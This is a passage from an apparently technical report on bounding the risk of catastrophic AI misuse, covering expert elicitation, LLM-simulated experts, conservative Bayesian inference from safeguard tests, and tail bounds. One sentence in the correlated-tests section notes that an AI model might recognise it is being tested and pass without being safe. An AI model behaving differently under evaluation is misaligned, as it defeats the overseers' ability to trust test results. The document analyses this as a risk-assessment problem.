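Kriegler and colleagues also asked about dependence by having participants state how one event would affect the probability of another, rather than give correlations. Participants gave a range for the factor by which that probability would change. Most participants expected some effect in 12 of the 20 possible pairs, and in seven of those they expected the first event to make the second more likely.

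The team then calculated a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events. For each event, they used only the answers from experts who had rated it as their strongest subject.

| Warming above the level in 2000 | Experts weighted equally | Weights free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

In the right-hand column, each expert's weight can range from zero to twice an equal share, and the calculation uses the weights that give the lowest result. For a single event, this is the same as averaging only the lower half of the experts' lower probabilities. As a check, the team tried many combinations of individual experts' answers, and at least 96% of the resulting intervals fell inside this method's interval.

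The lower bounds are good evidence that these experts didn't regard the danger as remote. The upper bounds were far less informative, at about 1 in every case except low warming with equal weights, where the bound was 0.86. The survey could therefore support a claim that the risk is substantial, but not the claim a developer needs for a safety case, that the risk is small. Kriegler and colleagues call their lower bounds "conservative" because they avoid overstating the danger, whereas a conservative estimate in a safety case avoids understating it.

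Even the lower bounds may be too high if worried scientists were more willing to take part, or if the questions made the events seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues hoped to limit the second problem by letting experts give a lower probability of zero to express doubt.

### How often experts' limits hold

If an expert's "at most 5%" should be 20%, every bound that uses it is too low. In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, the average expert's 90% intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time. If half of the misses were above the interval, the true value exceeded the expert's 95th percentile 32% of the time. If the limits used here were exceeded that often, the sum rule would give a bound of 96%, instead of 15%, on the probability that L is above 100.

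*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed a much larger body of evidence, with 530 experts and 580 questions from 49 studies. All the studies used the "classical model", which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, about 5% of the answers should fall below the lowest, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The score for statistical accuracy is the probability that an accurate expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 5%.

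An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving extremely wide ranges, so a second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores and gives more weight to experts with a higher product.

Luck alone does not explain the differences in experts' scores. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel and recalculated the scores, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average accuracy was in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if luck explained the scores.

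Performance weights, which are based on experts' scores, usually worked better than equal weights. When the researchers set the weights with 80% of a study's questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights gave the higher product of scores in 42 of the 49 studies. But this advantage came from narrower distributions. The average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5. For an upper bound on risk, a distribution that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide, so equal weights look at least as suitable. Combining experts who were mostly inaccurate on their own also gave a fairly accurate result, which is encouraging.

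However, scoring can't reveal much about the tail. The studies averaged about 12 questions each. Suppose the truth exceeds an expert's 95th percentiles 15% of the time, three times as often as it should. With 12 questions, there is still a 44% chance that this happens no more than once, which would look unremarkable. Limits at the 1.7% level are even harder to check. Colson and Cooke also note, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), that researchers can rarely test the method on the quantities they want to know. For harms that have never happened, even similar questions with known answers are hard to find.

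In AI risk modelling, Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises and had superforecasters question their reasoning. This may well reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't measure how much remains. An analyst who uses the sum rule can still show how overconfidence would change the bound. If the assessors' 5% should be 10% for every input, the bound on the probability that L exceeds 100 becomes 30%.

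### Combining the bounds of several experts

Suppose three experts state that the probability of S, the chance of success, exceeding 1 in 1,000 is at most 1%, 4% and 10% respectively. These bounds can be combined by taking the highest, 10%, which is called the envelope, or the average, 5%. Adding 5% for each of the other two inputs, the probability that L exceeds 100 is at most 20% with the envelope and 15% with the average.

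The envelope holds as long as at least one expert's bound does. But adding an expert can never lower it, and a single expert who won't rule anything out makes it uninformative. The average is less sensitive to one extreme answer, but it is too low if the most cautious expert is right. The variable weights of Kriegler and colleagues are a compromise between the two. In this example, the 10% would get double weight, the 4% its normal weight and the 1% none, giving 8%.

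Whichever weights they use, analysts should average the probabilities that experts assign to each value rather than average the experts' quantiles. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts whose 90% intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely to contain the true value.

One-sided limits have the same problem. Imagine that one expert allows at most a 5% chance of more than 10 attempts a year, and another allows at most a 5% chance of more than 1,000. The average of the two limits is 505. But the second expert's limit is consistent with a 100% chance of more than 505 attempts, so the average probability of more than 505 could be as high as 52.5%. The average probability of more than 1,000 attempts is at most 5%, so the higher limit is safe to use.

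### Language models as simulated experts

Simulated experts could make elicitation much cheaper, but there is little evidence so far that their tail estimates are reliable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) found that in the ransomware scenario from the first section, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. If these are percentage points, the average difference could be larger than a 5% exceedance probability itself. Agreement with human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy, because human experts are often overconfident.

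The simulated experts disagreed less than the humans did. They may have had good reasons to agree, but Barrett and colleagues point out that personas played by a language model may be less diverse than real people. An envelope of the simulated experts' answers would then be too narrow. Their answers also sometimes implied that the risk falls as an AI model masters harder tasks, whereas the human estimates always rose. Barrett and colleagues think the simulated panel may systematically underestimate the total risk.

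The bias may vary by task. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of language models in structured elicitation, cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings and had a positive bias. It also cites evidence that language models are nearly as accurate as human crowds on forecasting questions with known outcomes. Newer models may do better than those in either comparison.

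Simulated experts have an advantage over human ones in that they can answer thousands of questions with known answers, so an analyst could measure how often the truth exceeds their 95th or even 99th percentiles. Twelve questions are too few for this. The test works only if the models did not see the answers in training, and even then a good record might not carry over to attacks that nobody has attempted.

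## Robust Bayesian analysis: using every prior that fits the evidence

The sum rule combines experts' statements but has no place for test results. If a developer tests a safeguard thousands of times and it never fails, the assessors should become more confident in it. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change, but it needs a complete prior distribution, and experts who will defend only one or two quantiles can't supply one. Robust Bayesian analysis instead updates every prior that fits their statements and reports the range of the posteriors. (This is the usual way to update a credal set, applied here to distributions over an unknown failure probability.)

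### Why the prior matters most when nothing fails

Let x be the unknown probability that a safeguard fails in one test. If the tests are independent, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − x)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests, this is 5% if x is 0.001, 74% if x is 0.0001, 97% if x is 0.00001 and 99.7% if x is 0.000001. Observing no failures in 3,000 tests is therefore strong evidence against a failure probability of 0.001, but it hardly distinguishes 0.00001 from 0.000001. For failure probabilities far below 1/n, the posterior has almost the same shape as the prior.

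Statisticians who know little about a probability often use a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, or the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. If a safeguard passes all of 3,000 tests, its expected failure probability is about 1 in 3,000 with the uniform prior and 1 in 6,000 with the Jeffreys prior. If it instead fails 30 of 30,000 tests, the two estimates differ by less than 2%.

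In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object that an analyst who picks a complete prior for convenience adds assumptions that nobody can justify. These assumptions may be harmless when the data outweigh them, but with few or no failures the conclusion can depend heavily on them. Safety assessors usually see few or no failures, because a system that fails often in tests is unlikely to be a candidate for release.

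### Three classes of priors

The statistician James Berger works with a class of priors because priors "can never be quantified or elicited exactly" (quoted in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, 2014). The analyst chooses a class, updates each prior in it and reports the smallest and largest posterior values of the quantity of interest. Classes differ in which features of the prior they hold fixed.

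The simplest class fixes the probabilities of certain intervals, as an expert does by stating quantiles. Another fixes moments, such as the mean. A third starts from a base prior and allows a limited departure from it:

prior = (1 − ε) × base prior + ε × q,

where q can be any distribution. This is the contamination class. If ε is 0.1, the analyst trusts the base prior with a weight of 90% and says nothing about the rest.

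Suppose the assessors want to claim that a safeguard's failure probability is at most 0.001. The table shows the range of their confidence (the probability that this claim is true) before and after 3,000 clean tests. The base prior in the last row is a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.0001, whose density falls steadily as the failure probability rises from zero.

| What the assessors hold fixed | Confidence before | Confidence after |
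|---|---|---|
| 90% probability of at most 0.0001 | 90% to 100% | 99.3% to 100% |
| Mean of 0.0002 | 80% to 100% | 98.8% to 100% |
| Base prior with 10% contamination | 90% to 100% | 99.3% to 100% |

The lower ends all come from priors that put some probability on a value just above 0.001. In the second row, that probability is 20% and the other 80% is on zero, which is the extreme case for Markov's inequality. In the third row, the contamination q is all on one point. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) uses the same approach for quantities with finitely many values. Contaminations concentrated on a single value generate the whole class, so an analyst needs to check only those.

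All three classes give reassuring results here because the tests went well. A small contamination matters much more when the data would be surprising under the base prior. Suppose the safeguard fails in three of the 3,000 tests. The base prior alone gives a 0.1% probability that the failure probability exceeds 0.001. With 10% contamination, that probability can be as high as 73%. Three failures are far more likely at a failure probability of 0.001 than under the base prior, so the data can shift most of the weight from the base prior to the contamination.

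Researchers have proposed many other classes. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019) compares the contamination class with one that multiplies powers of the two distributions instead of averaging them. The total variation class contains every distribution that gives each event a probability within ε of its probability under a base distribution. For safety assessment, the class that fixes probabilities on intervals is probably the easiest to defend, since it requires neither a base prior nor an exact mean.

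### Conservative Bayesian inference after clean tests

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) reports only the least favourable end of the range. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for assessing safety-critical software. In its basic form, the assessor states before testing only that the failure probability is at most e, with confidence t. CBI then calculates how confident the assessor can be, after n tests without a failure, that this probability is at most p, where p is larger than e.

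For any prior, let A be the probability that x is at most p and all n tests are clean, and let B be the probability that x is above p and all n tests are clean. By Bayes' theorem,

confidence after the tests = A / (A + B).

The worst prior makes A as small and B as large as the assessor's statement allows. Since (1 − x)ⁿ falls as x rises, A is smallest when the probability t that belongs at or below e sits exactly at e. The remaining 1 − t can go anywhere above e. Any part of it between e and p would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. It puts all of it just above p, where a system breaks the claim but is as likely as possible to pass the tests. The least confidence is therefore

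t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst prior has only two points, one where the system only just meets the stated goal and one where it is just bad enough to break the claim. Tests without failures are least able to distinguish these two possibilities. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version that allows failures. They show that every prior gives the same confidence as some prior with one point in each of three regions (up to e, from e to p, and above p). Removing the middle point always lowers the confidence, so the worst prior has only the other two.

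With e = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the two probabilities of a clean record are 0.741 and 0.0497. The clean tests multiply the odds in favour of the claim by their ratio, 14.9.

| Prior confidence t | Least confidence after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.623 |
| 0.5 | 0.937 |
| 0.9 | 0.993 |

A classical statistician would say that 3,000 clean tests give 95% confidence in a limit of 0.001, whatever anyone believed beforehand. The first row shows that an assessor who starts with little trust in the system can't conclude from those tests that the limit holds with 95% probability.

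If p is only slightly above e, the two points are almost equally likely to produce a clean record, so the tests barely raise the confidence above t. If p is below e, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because the assessor's statement allows a prior that puts no probability at or below p, and no number of clean tests can raise a probability of zero. An assessor who wants to claim more than the original goal needs a further statement about values below e.

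CBI also applies to the invented example, in which the chance of success S has a median of 1 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000. With two quantiles, the worst prior has three points. If the assessors observed 3,000 realistic trial attacks and all of them failed, the probability that S exceeds 1 in 1,000 would fall from 5% to at most 0.5%. If S is also independent of the number of attempts N and the deaths per success H, the sum rule would then lower the bound on the probability of more than 100 expected deaths a year from 15% to 10.5%.

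Without that independence, the bound rises to 20%. The failed attacks make low values of S more probable. If low values of S go together with many attempts or many deaths per success, the failed attacks make those more probable too, which is another case of dilation.

### Test miles for autonomous vehicles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety. That would take existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

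Zhao and colleagues used the same data to ask how much prior evidence would help. Human drivers in the United States caused 10.9 deaths per billion miles in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. For CBI, they assumed that the developer aims for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the vehicle meets this goal needs only 69 million miles to reach the same 95% confidence, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The formula implies that the two methods require the same distance when the prior confidence is just under 50%.

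The more trusting assessor needs 206 million fewer miles, and other evidence has to justify that trust. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the track record of similar systems, and simple safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, so engineers can verify them. One example is a subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for an AI model that answers open-ended questions, so 90% prior confidence in a very low failure probability would be hard to justify.

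Less demanding targets need far fewer tests. For a limit of 0.001 and a goal of 0.0001, the assessor with 90% prior confidence reaches 95% confidence after about 830 clean tests, while the classical method requires almost 3,000.

If some deaths occur, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence in a limit on the death rate changes, as the next table shows. The last column assumes a prior confidence of 90%.

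| Deaths observed | Limit, deaths per billion miles | Classical | Uniform prior | CBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 | 0.243 billion | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 8.72 | 4.97 billion | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical figures aren't comparable with the others. Having 43 deaths in 4.97 billion miles gives a rate of about 8.7 per billion, the same as the limit, so that record can't give 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. The uniform prior is a fairer comparison. CBI requires about three times as many miles as the uniform prior after one death, and about twelve times as many after 43.

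These CBI figures also depend on an assumed lower limit on the death rate. When deaths occur, the worst prior moves the good vehicle from the goal to the lowest possible death rate, where even one death would be extraordinary, so that every death counts as strongly as possible against the vehicle being good. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to set a floor, and chose one death per million billion miles to allow for causes such as a burst tyre. A floor a thousand times lower would raise the 3.88 billion miles to about 5.6 billion, and the 78.9 billion to about 113 billion. With no floor, a single death would permanently reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero.

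### A general solution for fixed intervals

Assessors may be able to defend several prior quantiles, and they may care more about whether the system will get through its next m uses without failing than about a limit on its failure probability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves this problem for any number of intervals with fixed probabilities and any number of test failures.

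The worst prior again puts the probability of each interval on a single point, and most of these points lie at one end of their interval. If the tests were clean, the points move as close as they can to one value, y, which satisfies

guaranteed probability of m clean uses = (1 − y)ᵐ × (m + n)/n.

The assessor who is 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, and who has seen 3,000 clean tests, can be at least 89.5% confident of no failure in the next 1,000 uses, compared with 81% before the tests. The worst prior puts 90% on a failure probability of 0.0001 and 10% on about 0.0004. A system with the higher failure probability had a 30% chance of passing the tests and has a 33% chance of failing within the next 1,000 uses. The worst prior uses this value because a much safer system would probably not fail in those uses, and a much less safe one would probably have failed the tests.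 The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed, since for the claim about a limit of 0.001 it put the same 10% just above 0.001.

With only two intervals, a single failed test reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, however many other tests succeed. The worst prior puts the better interval's probability on a perfect system, which the failure rules out, and the other interval's probability on a system that almost always fails. The assessor therefore needs at least three intervals, including one that separates a very reliable system from a perfect one. The floor on the death rate solved the same problem for vehicles.

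To show how much a convenient prior can hide, Salako and Muhammad compared the uniform prior with all priors that assign the same probability as it does to each of three intervals: 0 to 1 in a million, 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The claim is that the system has a 99% probability of getting through 46 uses.

| Failures in the tests | Tests needed, uniform prior | Tests needed, worst prior |
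|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The gap is large partly because a uniform prior is an odd choice for a system designed to be safe. It gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. But it is a common default, and the table shows that much of its apparent efficiency comes from its shape within the intervals. As the assessor uses more and narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

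Salako and Muhammad distinguish conservatism from robustness. A robust analysis measures the gap between the lowest and highest posterior values, and a small gap means that the choice of prior hardly matters. A conservative analysis tests only whether the worst value is acceptable, however wide or narrow the range is.

### What if the tests are correlated?

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests are independent. That assumption can fail if the test cases are all easy for the same reason, if the method for detecting failures misses some, or if an AI model recognises that it is being tested. A system could then pass thousands of tests without being safe.

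Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include doubt about whether tests are independent in the prior. Their model has two unknowns, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so later tests add no information and the probability of a clean record is 1 − x however many tests there are.

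They applied the model to a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the United Kingdom, where a safety system was to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. For an assessor who assigns a 5% prior probability to the tests being positively correlated, the guaranteed confidence first rises as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero.

A smaller doubt, a 1% probability that the tests are positively correlated, has the same effect in the example with e = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and t = 0.9, as the last column below shows.

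| Clean tests | Least confidence, independent tests | Least confidence, 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

The decline follows from the assessor's statements, though it looks absurd. In the worst case, a good system has a failure probability of exactly 0.0001, so it should fail about ten times in 100,000 tests. If it never fails, the better explanation is that the tests can't reveal failures. A real assessor would more likely conclude that the system's failure probability is below 0.0001, but nothing in the prior statement supports that.

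A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on a system's failure probability. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), an assessor sees a system pass 100,000 tests without a failure. The system's target failure probability is 1 in 100,000. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.000047. If the assessor allows a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, the 99% limit is 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. Negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference when no test has failed.

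Two things can stop the decline. One is evidence that the system might have no faults. If the 90% confidence in the example applied to a failure probability of zero, the guaranteed confidence would level off at 98.9% instead of falling. Such evidence may be realistic for a simple shutdown circuit, but hardly for a large neural network. The other is a failed test followed by many passes, which rules out perfect correlation. The confidence can then eventually approach 100%, though this takes far more tests.

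An assessor can also look for direct evidence that the tests would reveal a failure, for instance by checking whether they catch planted faults. For a limit of 0.001, such a check could be more useful than another 10,000 tests without a failure.

### Can small changes to the model move the answer anywhere?

A more general objection concerns the statistical model that links the unknown quantity to the data. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove that two analysts with almost identical models and the same data can reach opposite conclusions, which they call brittleness.

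For example, suppose an analyst wants to estimate the tail of a loss distribution from one loss, recorded to the nearest cent, and every distribution in the model gives each possible amount a probability below one in a million. Someone then alters each thin-tailed distribution so that it gives zero probability to the exact amount in the data. No event's probability changes by more than one in a million, so no practical test could distinguish the old model from the new one. Yet the data are impossible under every altered distribution, so the posterior moves entirely to the fat-tailed ones. Altering the fat-tailed distributions instead would move the posterior entirely to the thin-tailed ones.

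The result means that an analyst can't defend a posterior just by arguing that the model is close to the truth. It doesn't mean that ordinary analyses are usually wrong, because nobody would make this change without knowing the data. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem seems to extend beyond Bayesian methods.

Owhadi and colleagues give a less contrived example, in which an analyst fits a normal distribution to data that are not normal. With enough data, the analyst will find the correct mean and standard deviation, but the tail can still be wrong. The probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean could be up to 14 million times what the normal distribution gives. Owhadi and colleagues concede that data from this extreme case would look obviously non-normal. A distribution with a normal-looking middle and somewhat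 fatter tails would be much harder to detect, and more data from the middle would not help.

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that posteriors can also be stable under small changes, and explains why this doesn't contradict brittleness. Stability depends largely on what counts as a small change. In the example with the loss, the altered model gives every event nearly the same probability as the original does, but the probability of the actual data has changed by an infinite factor.

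Owhadi and colleagues find that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. This favours CBI, whose tests either pass or fail, but only if the data are reasonably likely under the model. Suppose the true probability of a clean record can differ by one percentage point from the model's estimate. For 3,000 tests, the model gives a clean record a probability of 74.1% at the goal and 5.0% at the limit. Changing these to 73.1% and 6.0% lowers the guaranteed confidence only from 99.3% to 99.1%. But a system at the goal would pass all of 100,000 tests only once in 22,000 attempts. An error of one percentage point is far larger than that probability, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. Correlated tests cause trouble for the same reason. As a clean record grows longer, it becomes so improbable under the original model that a small doubt about the model outweighs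 that probability.

### New versions and new conditions

Developers update AI systems often, but a clean record describes only the version that produced it. Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to this case by also having the assessor state their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The table shows how far the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim.

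| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed for an untested vehicle because the assessor in that case was 90% sure that the vehicle met its goal, while here the 90% applies only to the old version. If someone is 90% sure that the old version meets the goal and 80% sure that the new one is no worse, the Fréchet bounds guarantee only 70% confidence that the new one meets the goal. Starting from 70% with no driving record would take about 194 million miles, so the old version's record reduces the requirement by about 24 million miles. If the two confidences add up to 100% or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

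The same theorem also applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent would be a change in attackers' methods, which can raise the failure probability even if the developer changes nothing.

A record of steady improvement is weak evidence that a new version is no worse than the last. Zhao and colleagues discuss how often human drivers have to take over from autonomous vehicles, a rate that has tended to fall as the technology matures. The rate can fall over many updates even if some of them make the vehicle more dangerous, and a forecast based on the trend can't reveal that the latest update is one of these until failures occur. The assessor needs evidence about the update itself, such as results from simulator tests before release.

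## What the bounds say about the most extreme outcomes

A limit on how often a loss exceeds some level doesn't limit how large the loss is when it does. In the invented example, L is the expected number of deaths a year. The assessors' quantiles bound fairly tightly the probability that L exceeds 100, but they hardly constrain the mean of L.

### Why the mean is harder to bound

For a quantity that can't be negative, the mean is the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities:

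mean of L = ∫₀^∞ P(L > x) dx.

A bound at one level limits the height of this curve from that level onwards, but the area also depends on how far the curve extends to the right. The sum rule shows that L exceeds 100 with a probability of at most 15%, wherever the rest of the tail lies. For the mean, the location of the tail is decisive. The 5% of probability that H, the deaths per success, has above 10,000 could lie at any value, so the quantiles alone allow an infinite mean. (Markov's inequality turns a known mean into a bound on exceedance probabilities, but it doesn't work in the other direction.)

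Suppose the assessors also cap attempts at 1,000 a year and deaths at 8 billion, roughly the world's population, both for a single attack and for a whole year of attacks. The table compares the resulting bounds, which hold under any dependence between the inputs, with the log-normal model from earlier sections.

| L exceeds | Upper bound from the quantiles and caps | Independent log-normal inputs |
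|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 10% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1 billion | 5% | less than 1 in 40 billion |

The bound falls slowly because the assessors said nothing about values above the 95th percentiles. L can exceed a billion only if H is above its 95th percentile, so the probability that L exceeds a billion is at most 5%, but nothing limits it further.

The largest possible mean is about 400 million deaths a year. The mean is this high only if H is 8 billion with a probability of 5% and at least one attack a year is expected to succeed in those same cases. The quantiles allow this because the chance of success, S, can be 1 in its top 5%. The other 95% of cases add almost nothing to the mean. With independent log-normal inputs, the mean is about 6 deaths a year. If those inputs rise and fall together, it is about 200,000, less than half the earlier figure of 440,000, because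 deaths are now capped at 8 billion a year.

The 400 million bound is 5% of the cap on deaths, which is the world's population. A cap of 80 million would give a bound of 4 million, even though the assessors would know no more about attacks. With the original cap, knowing that the inputs are independent would lower the bound only to about 30 million. Assessors who report such a bound should also report the cap, since readers could otherwise mistake a figure based on the world's population for a finding about AI.

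### What shape assumptions buy

Making assumptions about the shape of the tail can lower these bounds without requiring a single distribution. The effect is easiest to see for H alone, whose quantiles and cap also allow a mean of about 400 million (5% of 8 billion).

A modest assumption is that the probability density of H does not increase at values above 10,000. In the worst case, the 5% of probability above 10,000 is then spread evenly up to 8 billion, which halves the largest possible mean. Assuming that the density has a single peak gives the same result. If the peak were above 10,000, the density would have to rise all the way up to it, but half of the probability lies below 100 and only 45% lies between 100 and 10,000. The peak therefore can't be above 10,000, and the density can't rise beyond that point.

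A stronger assumption is that the density is convex beyond 10,000, so its decline never speeds up and it can't drop suddenly to zero at the cap. The worst case is then a straight line that slopes down to zero at 8 billion. The average of this tail lies a third of the way from 10,000 to 8 billion.

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, add two facts about the threshold where the tail begins: the height η of the density there, and the rate ν at which it is falling. A convex density must then stay above the straight line that starts at height η and falls at rate ν. The triangle under this line has an area of η²/(2ν), and that much probability has to stay close to the threshold. If β is the total probability above the threshold, the probability beyond the end of the triangle is at most

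β − η²/(2ν).

The assessors in the example did not state η or ν. For illustration, suppose both match the log-normal curve for H at 10,000 deaths. The triangle then contains 1.2% of the probability and ends at about 16,300 deaths, which leaves at most 3.8% for higher death tolls.

| Assumption about H above 10,000 | Largest probability of more than 1 billion | Largest mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 400 million |
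| Density never rises | 4.4% | 200 million |
| Density is also convex | 3.8% | 133 million |
| Height and slope at 10,000 are also known | 2.9% | 102 million |

Together, the assumptions lower the worst-case mean by a factor of about four, but it still depends on the cap. Lam and Mottet prove that without a cap, the worst-case mean is infinite even for a convex tail whose height and slope are known. This is because a small amount of probability can always move further out while the density stays convex.

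Each assumption also rules out something that could be true. Convexity excludes bumps in the tail, which Lam and Mottet describe as "surprising", and they point out that all common families of distributions have convex tails. But a bump is quite plausible for a pandemic, because an engineered pathogen might either infect a few hundred people and die out or spread around the world, with little probability in between. Assessors unsure which would happen have two separate clusters of probability, and a single-peaked distribution leaves out the worse one. The bound also requires values for the height and slope at the threshold. Lam and Mottet estimate them from data, but no one has data on AI-assisted attacks that killed about 10,000 people.

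These gains may also fail to carry over to L. If the assessors assume a density that never rises only for H, the bound on the mean of L stays close to 400 million, because L can reach the cap of 8 billion even when H is far below it. For example, a thousand successful attacks could kill 8 million people each. To halve the bound for L, the assessors would have to defend the same assumption for L itself.

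Another quantile would help more than any of these shapes. If the assessors could defend a probability of at most 0.1% that H exceeds a million, the largest possible mean of H would fall from 400 million to about 8 million. But a dozen test questions are too few to show whether experts' 0.1% estimates are accurate.

### Staying close to a reference distribution

Another way to limit the tail is to allow only a bounded departure from a reference distribution, as the contamination class does with a base prior. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines this as finding the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in a set, which is a credal set. Kuhn and colleagues trace the method to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance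 of demand are known. They note that sets defined by moments, such as the mean and variance, always include implausible distributions, which led researchers to define sets by their distance from a reference distribution. An assessor who only wants a bound can calculate the worst case without choosing a decision.

The most common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the alternative and the reference when the alternative is true. At a distance of 0.1, about 30 observations would be needed on average before the data favoured the alternative by 20 to 1. This is a small departure, and a handful of incidents would not be enough to detect it.

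Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, show how to find the worst exceedance probability within a given distance δ. If the reference distribution gives a probability p, the worst case q is the larger solution of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = δ.

The next table applies this to L, with independent log-normal inputs as the reference and δ = 0.1. It also shows the result for the Rényi divergence of degree 2, which averages the likelihood ratio before taking the logarithm, so it penalises large ratios more heavily.

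| L exceeds | Reference | Worst case, Rényi | Worst case, Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| 1 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 4,900 | 1.1% |

At 100 deaths, both worst cases are well below the 15% that the quantiles allow. At a million deaths, the Kullback–Leibler bound is about 27,000 times the reference probability, because the divergence from adding a given probability to the tail grows only with the logarithm of how improbable the tail was under the reference. Blanchet and Murthy prove that a Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood, however small, typically contains distributions with an infinite mean or variance. They prefer Rényi divergences, which allow heavier tails than the reference but not "prohibitively" heavy ones.

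With the same δ and the same reference, the two measures give bounds that differ by a factor of more than 50 at a million deaths. Choosing between them means making an assumption about the tail, and data from ordinary incidents can't show which choice is right. The method works best when the reference distribution is well supported in its middle range and the assessor is mainly worried about moderate errors. If the reference was chosen only for convenience, there is no clear justification for assuming that the true distribution is close to it.

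### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory goes further and specifies a formula for the tail. Suppose that the largest value in a sample, after suitable rescaling, settles into a stable distribution as the sample grows. Then for a high enough threshold u, the part of the distribution above u is close to a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, the quantity has a maximum. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ) and the tail falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power of y, and the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

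The condition about maxima is mild, and most textbook distributions meet it. But the theory doesn't specify how high the threshold must be, which makes it difficult to apply in practice. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (Bai, Lam and Zhang, 2023) explains that a higher threshold makes the formula fit better but may leave too little data above it to estimate ξ and σ. In small samples, there may be no threshold at which the formula fits well and enough data remains.

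Errors in ξ have large effects. Suppose H has a 5% probability of exceeding 10,000 and σ is also 10,000. The probability that H exceeds a million is then 1 in 51,000 if ξ is 0.5 and 1 in 2,000 if ξ is 1. Without a cap, the mean is finite if ξ is 0.5 but infinite if ξ is 1.

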